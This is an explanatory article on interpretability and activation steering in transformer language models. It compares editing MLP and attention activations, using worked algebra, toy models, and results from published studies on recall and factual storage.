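# Choosing between MLP and attention activations when editing a transformer, from single tokens to whole topics

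## Attention layers, MLP layers and the size of a behaviour

A transformer language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token of the text so far, the network computes a long list of numbers and revises it layer by layer, then uses the final version to predict the next token. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Anyone with access to the model's internals can read the activations while it runs, and can also change them, which alters its output without retraining.

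Each transformer layer has two parts, and an edit can target either one. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, a simple two-step network, then processes each token separately. A common rule of thumb is to use MLP activations for a behaviour that comes down to predicting one token, and attention activations for a topic, style or persona spread over many tokens. Testing this rule requires some idea of what each sublayer adds to the computation and what counts as a small or large behaviour.

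### One token through one layer

After the prompt "The animal with the trunk is", the next token should be "an", because the likely continuation is "an elephant". The model predicts that token at the last position, which holds "is", a word that gives no hint of elephants. The information needed for the prediction has to reach that position from the earlier words or come from the model's weights.

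The residual stream is a vector at each token position. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for a token such as the word "is", and each attention and MLP sublayer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

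Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters a layer. The layer makes two updates:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + a_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{out}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + m_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention output and $m_i$ is the MLP output. The order matters, because the MLP works on a vector that already contains what attention has just added. (Each sublayer also rescales its input before using it, a step called layer normalisation, which these equations omit.)

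The attention output is a sum over attention heads, parallel units that each copy information from chosen earlier positions to the current one. In the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give, head $h$ contributes

$$a_i^{h} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{h}\; x_j\, W_V^{h} W_O^{h}, \qquad a_i = \sum_h a_i^{h}$$

The index $j$ runs over the current position and all earlier ones. The attention weights $A_{ij}^h$ are positive, add up to one, and set how much each position counts. The model computes them by comparing the vector at position $i$ with the vector at each position $j$. The matrix $W_V^h$ maps $x_j$ to a much smaller vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and $W_O^h$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The attention weights therefore determine which positions a head copies from, while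 these two matrices determine what it copies. In the example, a head at "is" might put most of its weight on "trunk" and add something about trunks to the vector at "is".

The MLP output has no sum over positions:

$$m_i = \sum_{k} n_k\, w_k^{\text{out}}, \qquad n_k = g\!\left(x_i^{\text{mid}} \cdot w_k^{\text{in}}\right)$$

Each term belongs to one MLP neuron. The neuron's input direction $w_k^{\text{in}}$ determines when it fires. The dot product of this direction with the residual stream is large when the two align, and the non-linear function $g$ turns that dot product into an activation $n_k$. The neuron then adds its output direction $w_k^{\text{out}}$, scaled by the activation, to the residual stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. A neuron that fires on "animal, with a trunk" could add a direction that makes "an" more likely,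 or one that represents elephants, which later layers use to determine the article.

*An Analogy for Understanding Transformers* illustrates this with a line of people, each holding a word and trying to guess the word held by the person in front. They cannot see one another's words, but they can shout questions. In this analogy, attention is the shouting and the MLP is the thinking each person does alone.

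### From the last vector to a score for each token

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The product is a raw score, or logit, for each token:

$$\text{logit}_t = x^{\text{final}} \cdot u_t$$

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Since $x^{\text{final}}$ is a sum, every logit is also a sum. *Patterns and Messages* (McCormick, 2025) describes the model's output vector as the input embedding, plus a weighted sum of the messages that attention brings in, plus a weighted sum of output neurons.

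The logit difference, the gap between two tokens' scores, is the useful number for a choice between them. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses it to study why a model prefers "has" to "have". If "an" scores 2 points above "a", it is $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as probable. Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, so the difference reflects only the model's preference between the two tokens.

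### Where an edit can go

A site is the place in the network where someone reads or changes an activation. Five kinds matter here.

| Site | Symbol | What it holds at one position |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | $x_i$, $x_i^{\text{mid}}$, $x_i^{\text{out}}$ | The embedding plus everything added so far |
| Attention output | $a_i$ | What one attention sublayer adds, all heads together |
| Attention head | $a_i^h$, or the smaller vector before $W_O^h$ | One head's share of the attention output |
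| MLP output | $m_i$ | What one MLP sublayer adds |
| MLP neuron | $n_k$ | A single number, the strength of one term in the MLP output |

Papers sometimes use these names loosely. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) calls the choice of site critical and compares the vector just before the attention output projection with the output of the MLP block. However, it also labels the MLP output "residual stream". This label matters little if the edit adds a fixed vector, because adding it to $m_i$ or to $x_i^{\text{out}}$ gives the same result.

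Replacing a layer's full output discards everything that earlier layers stored at that position, whereas replacing only the MLP output leaves it intact. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, overwrote the full layer output in some models but could change only the MLP output in one. A large effect from the first edit and a small one from the second would therefore not show that the models differ, and the paper treats its full-layer figures as upper bounds on a layer's importance.

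### Three sizes of behaviour

Granularity is how much of the output a behaviour covers. The smallest case is a single-token behaviour, which can be measured completely from the next-token probabilities. The standard example is the choice between "a" and "an", measured by the difference between their logits at one position.

Choosing between two words, such as "film" and "movie", is a slightly larger behaviour. Grammar allows either and the meaning barely changes, so the choice depends mostly on the dialect and register of the surrounding text. A logit difference still measures the choice at any one position. But a text that uses "film" in its first paragraph will usually use it again later, so the choice is also partly a matter of the whole text's style.

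Staying on the subject of pets is a whole-response behaviour, a property spread over many generated tokens. Words like "leash" and "vet" carry the topic, but most of the tokens between them would fit any subject, so no single position shows whether the reply has the property. To measure it, researchers have to let the model write and then score the text. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) used a simple word-based classifier. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model to grade each reply from 0 to 100, once for the desired trait and once for coherence. The coherence grade is necessary because a strong edit can produce the trait but make the text incoherent.

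The size of a behaviour does not determine the timing of the edit. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) distinguishes intervening at one time step from intervening at every step. Editors usually use one-step edits for single tokens and every-step edits for topics, but an edit at every position can shift one later word, and an edit to the prompt alone may affect a whole reply.

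### Finding a feature and changing it

A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that represents a recognisable property of the text, such as "this is about pets". We find a feature by reading activations and edit it by changing them. Tamkin and colleagues trained models whose activations are sums of a few vectors, called codes, from a fixed learned list. They first looked for codes that were active when a behaviour was present, then switched those codes on during generation to test whether the behaviour followed. To find candidates for topics, they kept only codes active on more than half the tokens of a passage, which is a fair numerical measure of "spread over many tokens".

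The simplest reading tool is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations from one site, labels each example (pets or not pets), and fits a linear classifier, which finds one direction that separates the two groups. An accurate probe shows that the information is present at the site, but not that later layers use it.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second, small network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

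$$h \approx \sum_f s_f\, d_f, \qquad \text{with most } s_f = 0$$

where $h$ is the activation, $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ and $s_f$ is its strength. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from a company that builds interpretability tools, describes an SAE as essentially a two-layer MLP with something added to promote sparsity. People find out what a feature stands for by looking at the passages where it is strong. An SAE describes the site it was fitted to, so an MLP-output SAE and an attention-output SAE of the same layer are two different dictionaries.

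On the writing side, the commonest tool is a steering vector, a vector $v$ added to activations during generation to make a behaviour more or less likely:

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

The coefficient $c$ sets the strength of the addition, and a negative $c$ suppresses the behaviour. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* notes that the addition can go into the residual stream or into the output of the attention or MLP block. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that repeating the addition at successive positions lets it influence predictions throughout a response.

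The vector can come from a probe or an SAE, but most often it is a difference-in-means, which is the average of activations with the behaviour minus the average of activations without it.

$$v = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{p \in T} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{p \in N} h(p)$$

For the pets example, $T$ would hold prompts that lead to replies about pets, and $N$ would hold similar prompts that lead to replies about other things. Izawa and colleagues also average $h$ over all the tokens of each response, so that the effects of particular words tend to cancel and what the responses share remains. For "a" against "an", that averaging would hide the signal, so it makes sense to use only the activation at the position just before the article as $h$. The method works at any site, which makes it useful for comparing sites, since the prompts can stay the same while only the site where we read and write activations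 changes.

Activation patching measures an activation's causal effect on the output by replacing its value in one run with its value from another. Suppose the trunk prompt gives a logit difference of +3 in favour of "an", and the matching prompt "The animal with the mane is" gives −2, because the expected answer is "a lion". A researcher replaces one layer's MLP output at "is" in the first run with the output from the second, and the difference falls from +3 to +0.5. Patching that one activation has moved the logit difference half of the way from +3 to −2.

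The choice of replacement value matters because a swap can damage a prediction in two ways, as Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It deletes what the old activation carried, and it may also insert information that contradicts the rest of the run, creating a combination that never occurred in training. Using prompts that differ in one word, like the two above, keeps the second kind of damage small. Such pairs are harder to construct for a whole response, which is one reason why most evidence on single tokens comes from patching, while most evidence on topics comes from steering.

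### The rule and the two claims inside it

As a rule of thumb, MLP activations (the MLP output or its neurons) are suited to reading or editing a single-token behaviour, and attention activations (the attention output or its heads) are suited to a whole-response behaviour.

The intuition comes almost directly from the two formulas. An MLP neuron resembles an if-then rule for one position, adding a direction if a pattern is present. When that direction lies close to the unembedding column for "an", the neuron raises the logit for "an", which is enough for a single-token behaviour. A topic, however, has to persist across many tokens. Four sentences into a reply about pets, the subject must still be available at positions whose own tokens are "and" or "the", and attention is the only part of a layer that can bring it forward from earlier text.

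Both halves of this argument are plausible, but neither is conclusive. In the elephant example, "trunk" reaches "is" only through an attention head, so attention plays a part in the single-token case too. The MLP runs at every position, so a neuron that keeps firing through a reply could sustain a topic without an edit to attention. Tamkin and colleagues come close to showing both halves in one paper. They shifted next-token predictions mainly through MLP codes in a small artificial task, and steered topics through attention codes in language models. But their topic experiments used models with codes only in the attention heads, so they don't show whether MLP codes would have worked as well.

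The rule therefore combines two claims, one about single tokens and one about topics, and either could be true without the other. If MLP neurons controlled both the choice of article and the topic of pets better than attention did, only the first claim would be true. Only the second would be true if a few attention heads controlled both better. Experiments on "a" versus "an" therefore don't show where to steer a persona. The rule is also unclear about "film" versus "movie", which falls under the first claim when someone measures it at one position and under the second when it is a habit throughout a text.

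## What the algebra says about the two sites

The layer equations settle part of the rule before any experiment. Take one layer at one token position, and write $x$ for the vector that enters the MLP ($x_i^{\text{mid}}$ in the notation above). If an editor adds a fixed vector $v$ to the attention output, the MLP receives $x+v$, and the layer's output is

$$x + v + \text{MLP}(x+v)$$

If the editor adds the same $v$ to the MLP output, the layer's output is

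$$x + v + \text{MLP}(x)$$

Both results contain $v$ in full. They differ only by the MLP's reaction to it:

$$\text{gap} = \text{MLP}(x+v) - \text{MLP}(x) \approx J(x)\,v = \sum_k g'(x\cdot w_k^{\text{in}})\,(v\cdot w_k^{\text{in}})\,w_k^{\text{out}}$$

The approximation holds for small $v$. $J(x)$ is the MLP's Jacobian, the matrix of its rates of change at $x$, and $g'$ is the slope of the non-linear function $g$. A neuron adds to the gap only if that slope is not zero and the neuron's input direction overlaps with $v$. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives this matrix and a version for the gated MLPs in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two input signals, so it contributes two terms.

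Every later layer takes its input from this layer's output, so $v$ has the same routes through the rest of the network in both cases.

### A layer with two neurons

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, one for being about pets and one for preferring "an" to "a". Let $g$ leave positive numbers unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Neuron A has input direction (1, 0) and output direction (0.1, 0.2). Neuron B has input direction (1, −4) and output direction (−0.5, 0).

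At $x = (2, 1)$, neuron A has activation 2. Neuron B's dot product is −2, so it stays off. The MLP output is (0.2, 0.4), and the layer's unedited output is (2.2, 1.4). We now add a pets vector at each site, first with strength 1 and then with strength 4.

| Vector added | Layer output, edit at attention output | Layer output, edit at MLP output | Gap | $J(x)\,v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3.3, 1.6) | (3.2, 1.4) | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.2) |
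| (4, 0) | (5.6, 2.2) | (6.2, 1.4) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.8) |

At strength 1, the first-order formula is exact because no neuron switches on or off. The gap is about a fifth as long as $v$, and adding (1.1, 0.2) to the MLP output would reproduce the attention edit at this position. At strength 4, neuron B switches on and reduces the output along the pets direction, an effect the first-order formula leaves out.

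The gap also varies from token to token. At a position where $x = (-3, 1)$, both neurons stay off with or without the (1, 0) edit, so the gap is zero. An edit to the attention output is therefore equivalent to the same edit at the MLP output plus a correction that depends on the token.

### The size of the gap in real models

In *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) measured the gap above with each layer's own attention output in place of $v$. They compared the MLP's output with and without that attention output in its input, and divided the change by the size of the MLP output.

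They then rewired some layers so that the MLP no longer received the attention output. In GPT-2-large, rewiring the 18 layers with the lowest scores raised the model's prediction loss by only 0.02, while rewiring just four high-scoring layers raised it by 0.29. In Mistral-7B, rewiring eight low-scoring layers raised it by 0.009, and rewiring four high-scoring ones raised it by 0.71. The gap therefore seems to be negligible in many layers and important in a few. An earlier paper, *Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers* (2023), explains the low scores by noting that the attention output is usually small compared with the stream it joins, so the MLP's input barely changes. The scores are only a rough guide for steering, since a steering vector may be longer than a typical attention output or point in a direction to which more neurons respond.

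In models that run the attention and MLP sublayers in parallel, a fixed vector has exactly the same effect at either output of a layer, because the MLP never receives its own layer's attention output. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes one such model, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes that GPT-J has the same design.

### What layer normalisation changes

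With layer normalisation, the MLP receives $N(x)$, a rescaled version of $x$, and the gap becomes

$$\text{MLP}(N(x+v)) - \text{MLP}(N(x)) \approx J\,J_N\,v$$

where $J$ is now the MLP's Jacobian at $N(x)$ and $J_N$ is the Jacobian of the normalisation step. $J_N$ shrinks $v$ in proportion to the length of $x$ and removes the part of $v$ that points along $x$.

The stream's length tends to grow with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that if each of $L$ layers adds an independent vector of length 1, the sum has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. On that estimate, a steering vector of length 1 is half as long as the stream after four layers and a sixth as long after 36. Real models are less regular. In Llama 3.1 70B, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the sublayers' contributions relative to the stream drop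 sharply near the middle and stay small until the last few layers. The same vector can therefore have quite different effects at different depths, so a fair comparison of attention and MLP sites has to use the same layer for both.

Normalisation also limits the gap between the two sites for strong edits. As the coefficient $c$ grows, $N(x+cv)$ approaches $N(v)$, so the change in the MLP's output levels off while $cv$ keeps growing. The difference between the sites therefore shrinks relative to the size of the edit. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) similarly splits the effect on the logits into the contribution of the added vector, which persists to the output through the residual stream, and a remainder.

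Some models also normalise the sublayer's output. *Peri-LN* (2025) lists Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) adds Gemma 3. If the code adds $v$ to one of these models before the output normalisation, the layer contributes $N(m+cv)$, and normalisation limits the size of that vector however large $c$ is. If it adds $v$ afterwards, the derivation above applies. Two experiments described as steering "the MLP output" of Gemma could therefore differ more from each other than an attention edit differs from an MLP edit.

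### How an MLP's output reaches later tokens

MLPs are local only in their input. Their output stays in the residual stream, where attention heads in later layers can copy it to later positions. This weakens the case for steering topics through attention, which rests partly on MLPs being local.

Suppose an editor adds $v$ to the MLP output at the word "leash", at position $p$. Leaving aside normalisation and any change in the attention weights, a head in the next layer adds this to a later position $i$:

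$$A_{ip}^{h}\; v\, W_V^{h} W_O^{h}$$

If the head at a later "and" puts 30% of its weight on "leash", it adds 0.3 times the transformed vector to the residual stream at "and". That residual stream now contains some information about pets that came from an MLP edit.

Steering usually adds $v$ at every position, and in that case the attention weights drop out, because they add up to one:

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{h}\,(x_j + v)\, W_V^{h} W_O^{h} = a_i^{h} + v\, W_V^{h} W_O^{h}$$

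Each head passes on the same transformed copy of $v$ wherever it attends. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses this to show that when a vector is added before the last layer's attention sublayer, its effect through the heads is the same as that of adding its transformed version just before the last MLP.

In practice the attention weights change somewhat, because the query and key vectors that set them come from the residual stream. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that a change to the stream alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together. But for vectors that steer a model's refusals, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that the important connections run mainly to attention values, later MLPs and the output matrix. Holding the attention weights fixed is therefore a reasonable approximation for those vectors.

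A vector $v$ added to the last layer's MLP output can change only the next-token scores at its own position. Each token $t$'s score changes by roughly $v \cdot u_t$, up to the final normalisation, where $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector. The same restriction applies to the last layer's attention output, because no later sublayer moves information between positions. The restriction comes from depth, so attention has no advantage over the MLP here. Even an edit this late can influence a whole response if it is repeated at every step, since each generated token becomes part of the input for the next.

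### How an MLP responds to the topic

MLP activations can also represent a topic across many tokens, provided attention keeps supplying it. For example, if an attention head has brought a pets direction to "and", a neuron whose input direction matches it will fire there, even though the word has nothing to do with pets.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, turned this dependence into an exact identity. Suppose that removing part of the prompt changes the vector entering the MLP from $x + \delta$ to $x$. The model can produce its original output from the shorter prompt if someone makes two changes. One adds $\delta$ to the MLP's output, just as a steering vector would. The other changes the MLP's first weight matrix $W$ by

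$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

This works because $(W+\Delta W)\,x = Wx + W\delta = W(x+\delta)$, so every neuron gets the input it would have had with the full prompt. The change has rank one, meaning it alters $W$ along a single input direction. It is also the smallest change that produces these inputs.

In the two-neuron layer, for example, let $x = (2, 1)$ and suppose the removed text contributed $\delta = (1, 0)$. The formula changes neuron A's input direction from (1, 0) to (1.4, 0.2) and neuron B's from (1, −4) to (1.4, −3.8). Their dot products with $x$ are now 3 and −1, the same as with the full prompt. Adding (1, 0) to the output then gives (3.3, 1.6), as in the table.

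The theorem requires $x$ to be non-zero, and the patch depends on the token, the layer and the text removed. The theorem states an equivalence, and Dherin and colleagues stress that the model never computes such a weight update. They checked the identity in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression problems, not on language. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the result and left tests on language models to future work. The split is the useful part for choosing a site, because it shows that context arriving through attention affects the layer's output both directly and through the MLP, so neither site holds all of its effect.

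### Edits that depend on the input

So far the editor has added the same vector for every token. Some methods instead train a small function that computes the edit from the current activation, for example $Bh$, where $h$ is the activation and $B$ is a learned matrix. The site then matters more, because it limits what the edit can depend on.

Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, compared edits to the MLP output (post-MLP) with edits to the layer's full output (post-block). In the extreme case they considered, the MLP's output matrix is zero, so the MLP output is zero for every token. Any edit computed from that output is then the same for every token, while a post-block edit can still vary with the residual stream. This proves that post-block edits can do some things that post-MLP edits cannot.

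Showing the opposite, that a post-block edit can do everything a post-MLP edit can, takes a strong assumption. If the MLP outputs and the rest of the stream lie in subspaces that share only the zero vector, a projection can separate them again, and a linear post-block edit can match any linear post-MLP edit exactly. In real layers the two usually overlap. For that case Adila and colleagues prove that the best post-block match has a relative squared error of

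$$\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}\,\sin^2\theta_i$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the sizes of the main components of the post-MLP edit across a dataset. The angles $\theta_i$ measure how far the edit's pattern across examples is from the patterns available in the layer's output. The error is small when the same examples are similar in both the edit and the layer's output.

The same paper reports that the MLP output has only 40–70% of the magnitude of the full layer output in a Llama model, and gives this as a reason to prefer the post-block site. That seems fair for edits computed from the activation, but it isn't a reason against adding a fixed vector to the MLP output. The paper's appendix acknowledges that a freely chosen edit can give identical results at the two sites.

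Adila and colleagues also analyse whether changing the MLP's input (a pre-MLP edit) can imitate fine-tuning, which changes the MLP's weights through further training. For small changes, a pre-MLP edit can imitate updates to the MLP's input matrices if a suitable shift in the input exists. It generally can't reproduce the effect of updates to the output matrix, but a post-MLP edit can.

This comparison counts only changes in the MLP's output, so it doesn't show that attention outputs are a worse place to edit. A vector $\delta$ added to the attention output also stays in the residual stream, so to first order its total effect is $(I+J)\,\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. If $I+J$ is invertible, the editor can produce any small change in the layer's output by choosing the right $\delta$. In the two-neuron layer at $x = (2, 1)$, small pre-MLP edits can move the MLP output only along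 (0.1, 0.2), but they can move the layer's output in any direction.

### Where practical differences can come from

If a fixed vector works well in attention and badly in the MLP of the same layer, the site alone is unlikely to be the reason, unless the layer has a large gap. The vectors themselves probably differ. Averages are linear, so the difference-in-means vectors around a layer satisfy

$$v_{\text{layer output}} = v_{\text{layer input}} + v_{\text{attention output}} + v_{\text{MLP output}}$$

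The attention and MLP vectors are separate terms in this sum and can differ in direction and length. With the same coefficient, a vector of length 2 makes an edit four times as large as one of length 0.5.

Editing only a few heads restricts the edit further, because a head whose inner vector has 128 numbers can write to at most 128 independent directions of the residual stream, which may have thousands. This could help by leaving out directions that damage the text. But the edits to the chosen heads still add up to one vector, which could be added to the MLP output instead. Changing a head's queries changes which tokens the head copies from, and the result depends on what those tokens contain, so in general no fixed vector added to the MLP output can reproduce it.

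The usual comparison extracts a vector from each site and adds it back at the same site, so it can't separate the effect of where the vector is extracted from the effect of where it is added. A better test would take one vector from attention and one from the MLP, scale them to the same length, and try each one at each site. According to the algebra, the results should depend mostly on where the vector came from.

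## Small trained models that separate word pairs, recall and topics

What each sublayer writes depends on training, so the algebra alone doesn't determine it. One way to find out is to train small transformers on artificial data, because the researcher then knows every pattern there is to learn and can check which weights hold each one.

### Recall with a generic answer mixed in

After "John gave a book to", both "the" and "Mary" can be good predictions. A model can predict "the" from the last word alone, because "to the" is a common phrase, but predicting "Mary" depends on her having been mentioned earlier. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) call the first kind of prediction a distributional association and the second in-context reasoning, and they build a task that needs both.

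Each sequence has 256 tokens, drawn from 65 characters and one extra noise token. One character is the trigger, and each sequence has its own randomly chosen correct answer. Most of the text follows the letter-pair frequencies of a small Shakespeare corpus, but the token after a trigger is the correct answer half the time and the noise token the other half. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model must predict the next token.

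Suppose the trigger is "q", the noise token is "#" and the answer in one sequence is "m". The text might contain "qm", "q#" and "qm" before the final "q". The model can memorise "#", which follows "q" in every sequence. It has to find "m" in the context, because the answer changes from sequence to sequence.

The model had two layers, each with an attention sublayer and an MLP. After training, it gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, which is right for this data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second MLP, the probability of the correct answer rose to about 0.98.

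The remaining attention forms an induction head, which works in two steps. In the first layer, each position receives a copy of the token before it. In the second, the head at the final "q" attends to earlier positions that follow a "q" and copies the token there. This head put its weight on the "m" positions and very little on the "#" positions, so the noise prediction had to come from the second MLP, whose input contains the final "q".

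Removing the MLP sublayer sets its output to zero, so it is an edit to MLP activations. This edit strengthened a behaviour that attention carries out by removing a competing prediction. Even in a model this small, the sublayer that computes a behaviour may not be the best one to edit.

The two MLPs also had different roles. Removing the first one made the model predict noise with high probability, so recall seems to depend on it.

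### Why the MLP learns the generic token

To explain the split, Chen and colleagues analysed a simpler model with one attention sublayer and a single matrix in place of the MLP. They started all trainable weights at zero and studied the first steps of gradient descent, which adjusts weights to reduce prediction error.

At the start, all $N+1$ tokens are equally likely. Each training example raises the score of the token that actually came next and lowers the others. The MLP's input at the last position always contains the trigger, so these pushes add up across examples. A step of size $\eta$ changes the score that the trigger gives to token $k$ by about

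$$\eta\left(p_k - \frac{1}{N+1}\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of sequences in which $k$ comes next. With 65 characters and noise at 0.5, that is $+0.485\,\eta$ for the noise token and $-0.007\,\eta$ for each of the others. The MLP therefore gets a strong and consistent signal from the first step.

The value matrix, which determines what a head copies, gets a much weaker training signal than the MLP. Attention weights start out uniform, so the matrix's input is an average over the whole context, and each token makes up roughly 1/65 of that average. The push towards the noise token through any one input token is therefore about 0.5/65, or 0.008. The average also differs from sequence to sequence, which adds random variation to the gradient. A higher learning rate would make up for the weak signal but would also amplify this variation, which only more examples can reduce. According to the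 theorem, the number of examples the MLP needs hardly grows with vocabulary size, while the number the value matrix needs is proportional to it.

The matrix that sets the attention weights receives no gradient in the first step, because the value matrix is still zero and where the head attends makes no difference. Once the value matrix is no longer zero and the MLP already predicts the noise token, the next step favours positions just after a trigger and, among those, correct answers over noise. The preference for correct answers is the most fragile part of the argument. According to an appendix, its derivation relies on the noise token being rarer in the context than ordinary tokens, and more frequent noise would reverse the result.

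The two-layer model trained in the same order. Within about five steps it predicted noise almost every time, and the induction head developed later.

By this argument, MLPs have an initial advantage in predicting whatever can be predicted from the current token. This includes "the" after "to" but not the "an" before "elephant", so the argument supports the first half of the rule of thumb for only some single-token behaviours.

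### How the storage site changes with the architecture

Chen and colleagues also varied the two MLPs. When the first layer had a full MLP and the second had a plain linear map, removing either one improved recall, but removing the first worked better. When the linear map was in the first layer, only removing the second-layer MLP helped. The noise association is therefore not always in the same part of the network.

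In a version without MLPs, attention had to store both the noise token and the recall rule. Cutting one of the first layer's value matrices to 5% of its rank (the number of independent directions in which it acts) improved recall slightly, but cutting it to 1% ruined the model.

A simpler model shows how recall and noise prediction can share a matrix. Let $W$ map the embedding of the token that attention has found to a score for every possible output. Recall needs a separate direction for each token, since "m" must lead to "m" and "k" to "k". The noise token needs the same score for every input, which takes only one direction. In experiments, this was the direction with the smallest non-zero singular value, which is the weakest direction the matrix used. For two possible answers and a noise level between 0.2 and 0.4, the paper proves that the full matrix keeps predicting the noise token at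 the rate it appears in the training data, while the matrix without its weakest direction eventually stops predicting it.

An editor could therefore remove the generic answer by editing attention if the model had stored it there. But the edit would have to be narrower, because the same matrix also does the recall.

*One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025) follows a similar model to convergence, which a first-step analysis can't do. It proves that the MLP's scores favour the noise token and the attention scores favour the correct answer, even when the noise token is more common. But most of this split follows from the proof's assumptions. The proof restricts the weights so that the MLP can write only the noise token, and it fixes the value matrix to the identity, so attention can only copy.

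The experiments also included six models with unrestricted weights. Four reached the lowest possible loss on the noisy task, but none could recall a token that had never been an answer during training. A pure copying rule would have handled new tokens, so ordinary training seems to have also stored something about particular tokens.

### "The" and "Spain" in a pretrained model

Chen and colleagues then looked for the same competition in Pythia, a family of language models with saved checkpoints from throughout training. They used layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), which Sharma, Ash and Misra introduced in 2023. LASER splits one weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by strength, and keeps only the strongest few. Unlike steering, it permanently changes the weights, but its effect on the output still shows what the discarded pieces contributed.

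LASER reduced the input matrix of the last MLP in Pythia-1B to 1.25% of its rank. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", this changed the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens.

| Next token | Full model | After LASER |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

LASER raised the logit difference between "Spain" and "the" from about −1.8 to +2.4. The full model already contains the fact, since it completes the prompt with "the north of Spain". LASER mostly removed a bias toward generic words. Adding "the country of" to the prompt also makes the model predict "Spain", without any edit.

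LASER had a similar effect on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that occurs once. On 100 such sentences, at training step 14,000, it raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3. Pythia-1B also learned in the same order as the small model. It predicted "the" strongly after about 10 steps but began to solve the name task only after about 2,000.

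On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the benefit of truncation depended on the prompt. With one worked example, truncation raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1%. With the standard eight examples, Phi-3's accuracy fell slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B lost about two points. The extra examples may already have much of the same effect as truncation. Chen and colleagues searched for the best layer, matrix and rank for each dataset, so these figures come from favourable settings.

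The experiments separate predictions by where their information comes from (the last token or the earlier text), but the size of the behaviour stays the same. Both "the" and "Spain" are single tokens, as are the noise token and the correct answer in the artificial task. The results therefore don't support the whole rule, even if they suggest that MLPs handle word pairs and attention handles context. In-context recall also differs from staying on a topic, because an induction head finds one token and copies it, whereas staying on the subject of pets means preferring many words, including ones that haven't appeared yet. The results do confirm, as the elephant example suggested, that a single-token behaviour can depend on attention.

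### Facts in value matrices and in MLPs

The model also has to retrieve "Spain" from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts in either its attention or its MLP sublayer. In their task, a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", appear among filler tokens, and the model must produce the answer.

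If the MLP stores the facts, attention picks out the two useful tokens and adds their vectors together, and the MLP maps each sum to its answer. If attention stores them, the value and output matrices map "France" to all of its answers (its capital and its president, for example) and "capital" to every capital. The score of an answer $a$ is then roughly

$$\text{score}(a) = [a \text{ is an answer for France}] + [a \text{ is a capital}]$$

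where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. "Paris" gets 2 and every other answer gets at most 1.

Whether the MLP or attention stores the facts, the number of parameters it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. When Nichani and colleagues trained models on 32 subjects and 32 relations, they could shrink the MLP and enlarge attention, or the reverse, and keep accuracy close to 100%. Attention always needed enough capacity to find the subject and relation among the filler. Total size mattered more than how it was divided between the two sublayers, and a model could store facts in both.

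The attention scheme can fail when an answer belongs to two relations. Suppose Jack was born in Boston and works in New York, and other people work in Boston. When the prompt asks where Jack works, both cities get a score of 2. A non-linear MLP can avoid this tie by responding to the combination of "Jack" and "works in". This gives some reason to expect MLPs to store facts whose answers belong to more than one relation, although a deeper network has other ways to combine two tokens.

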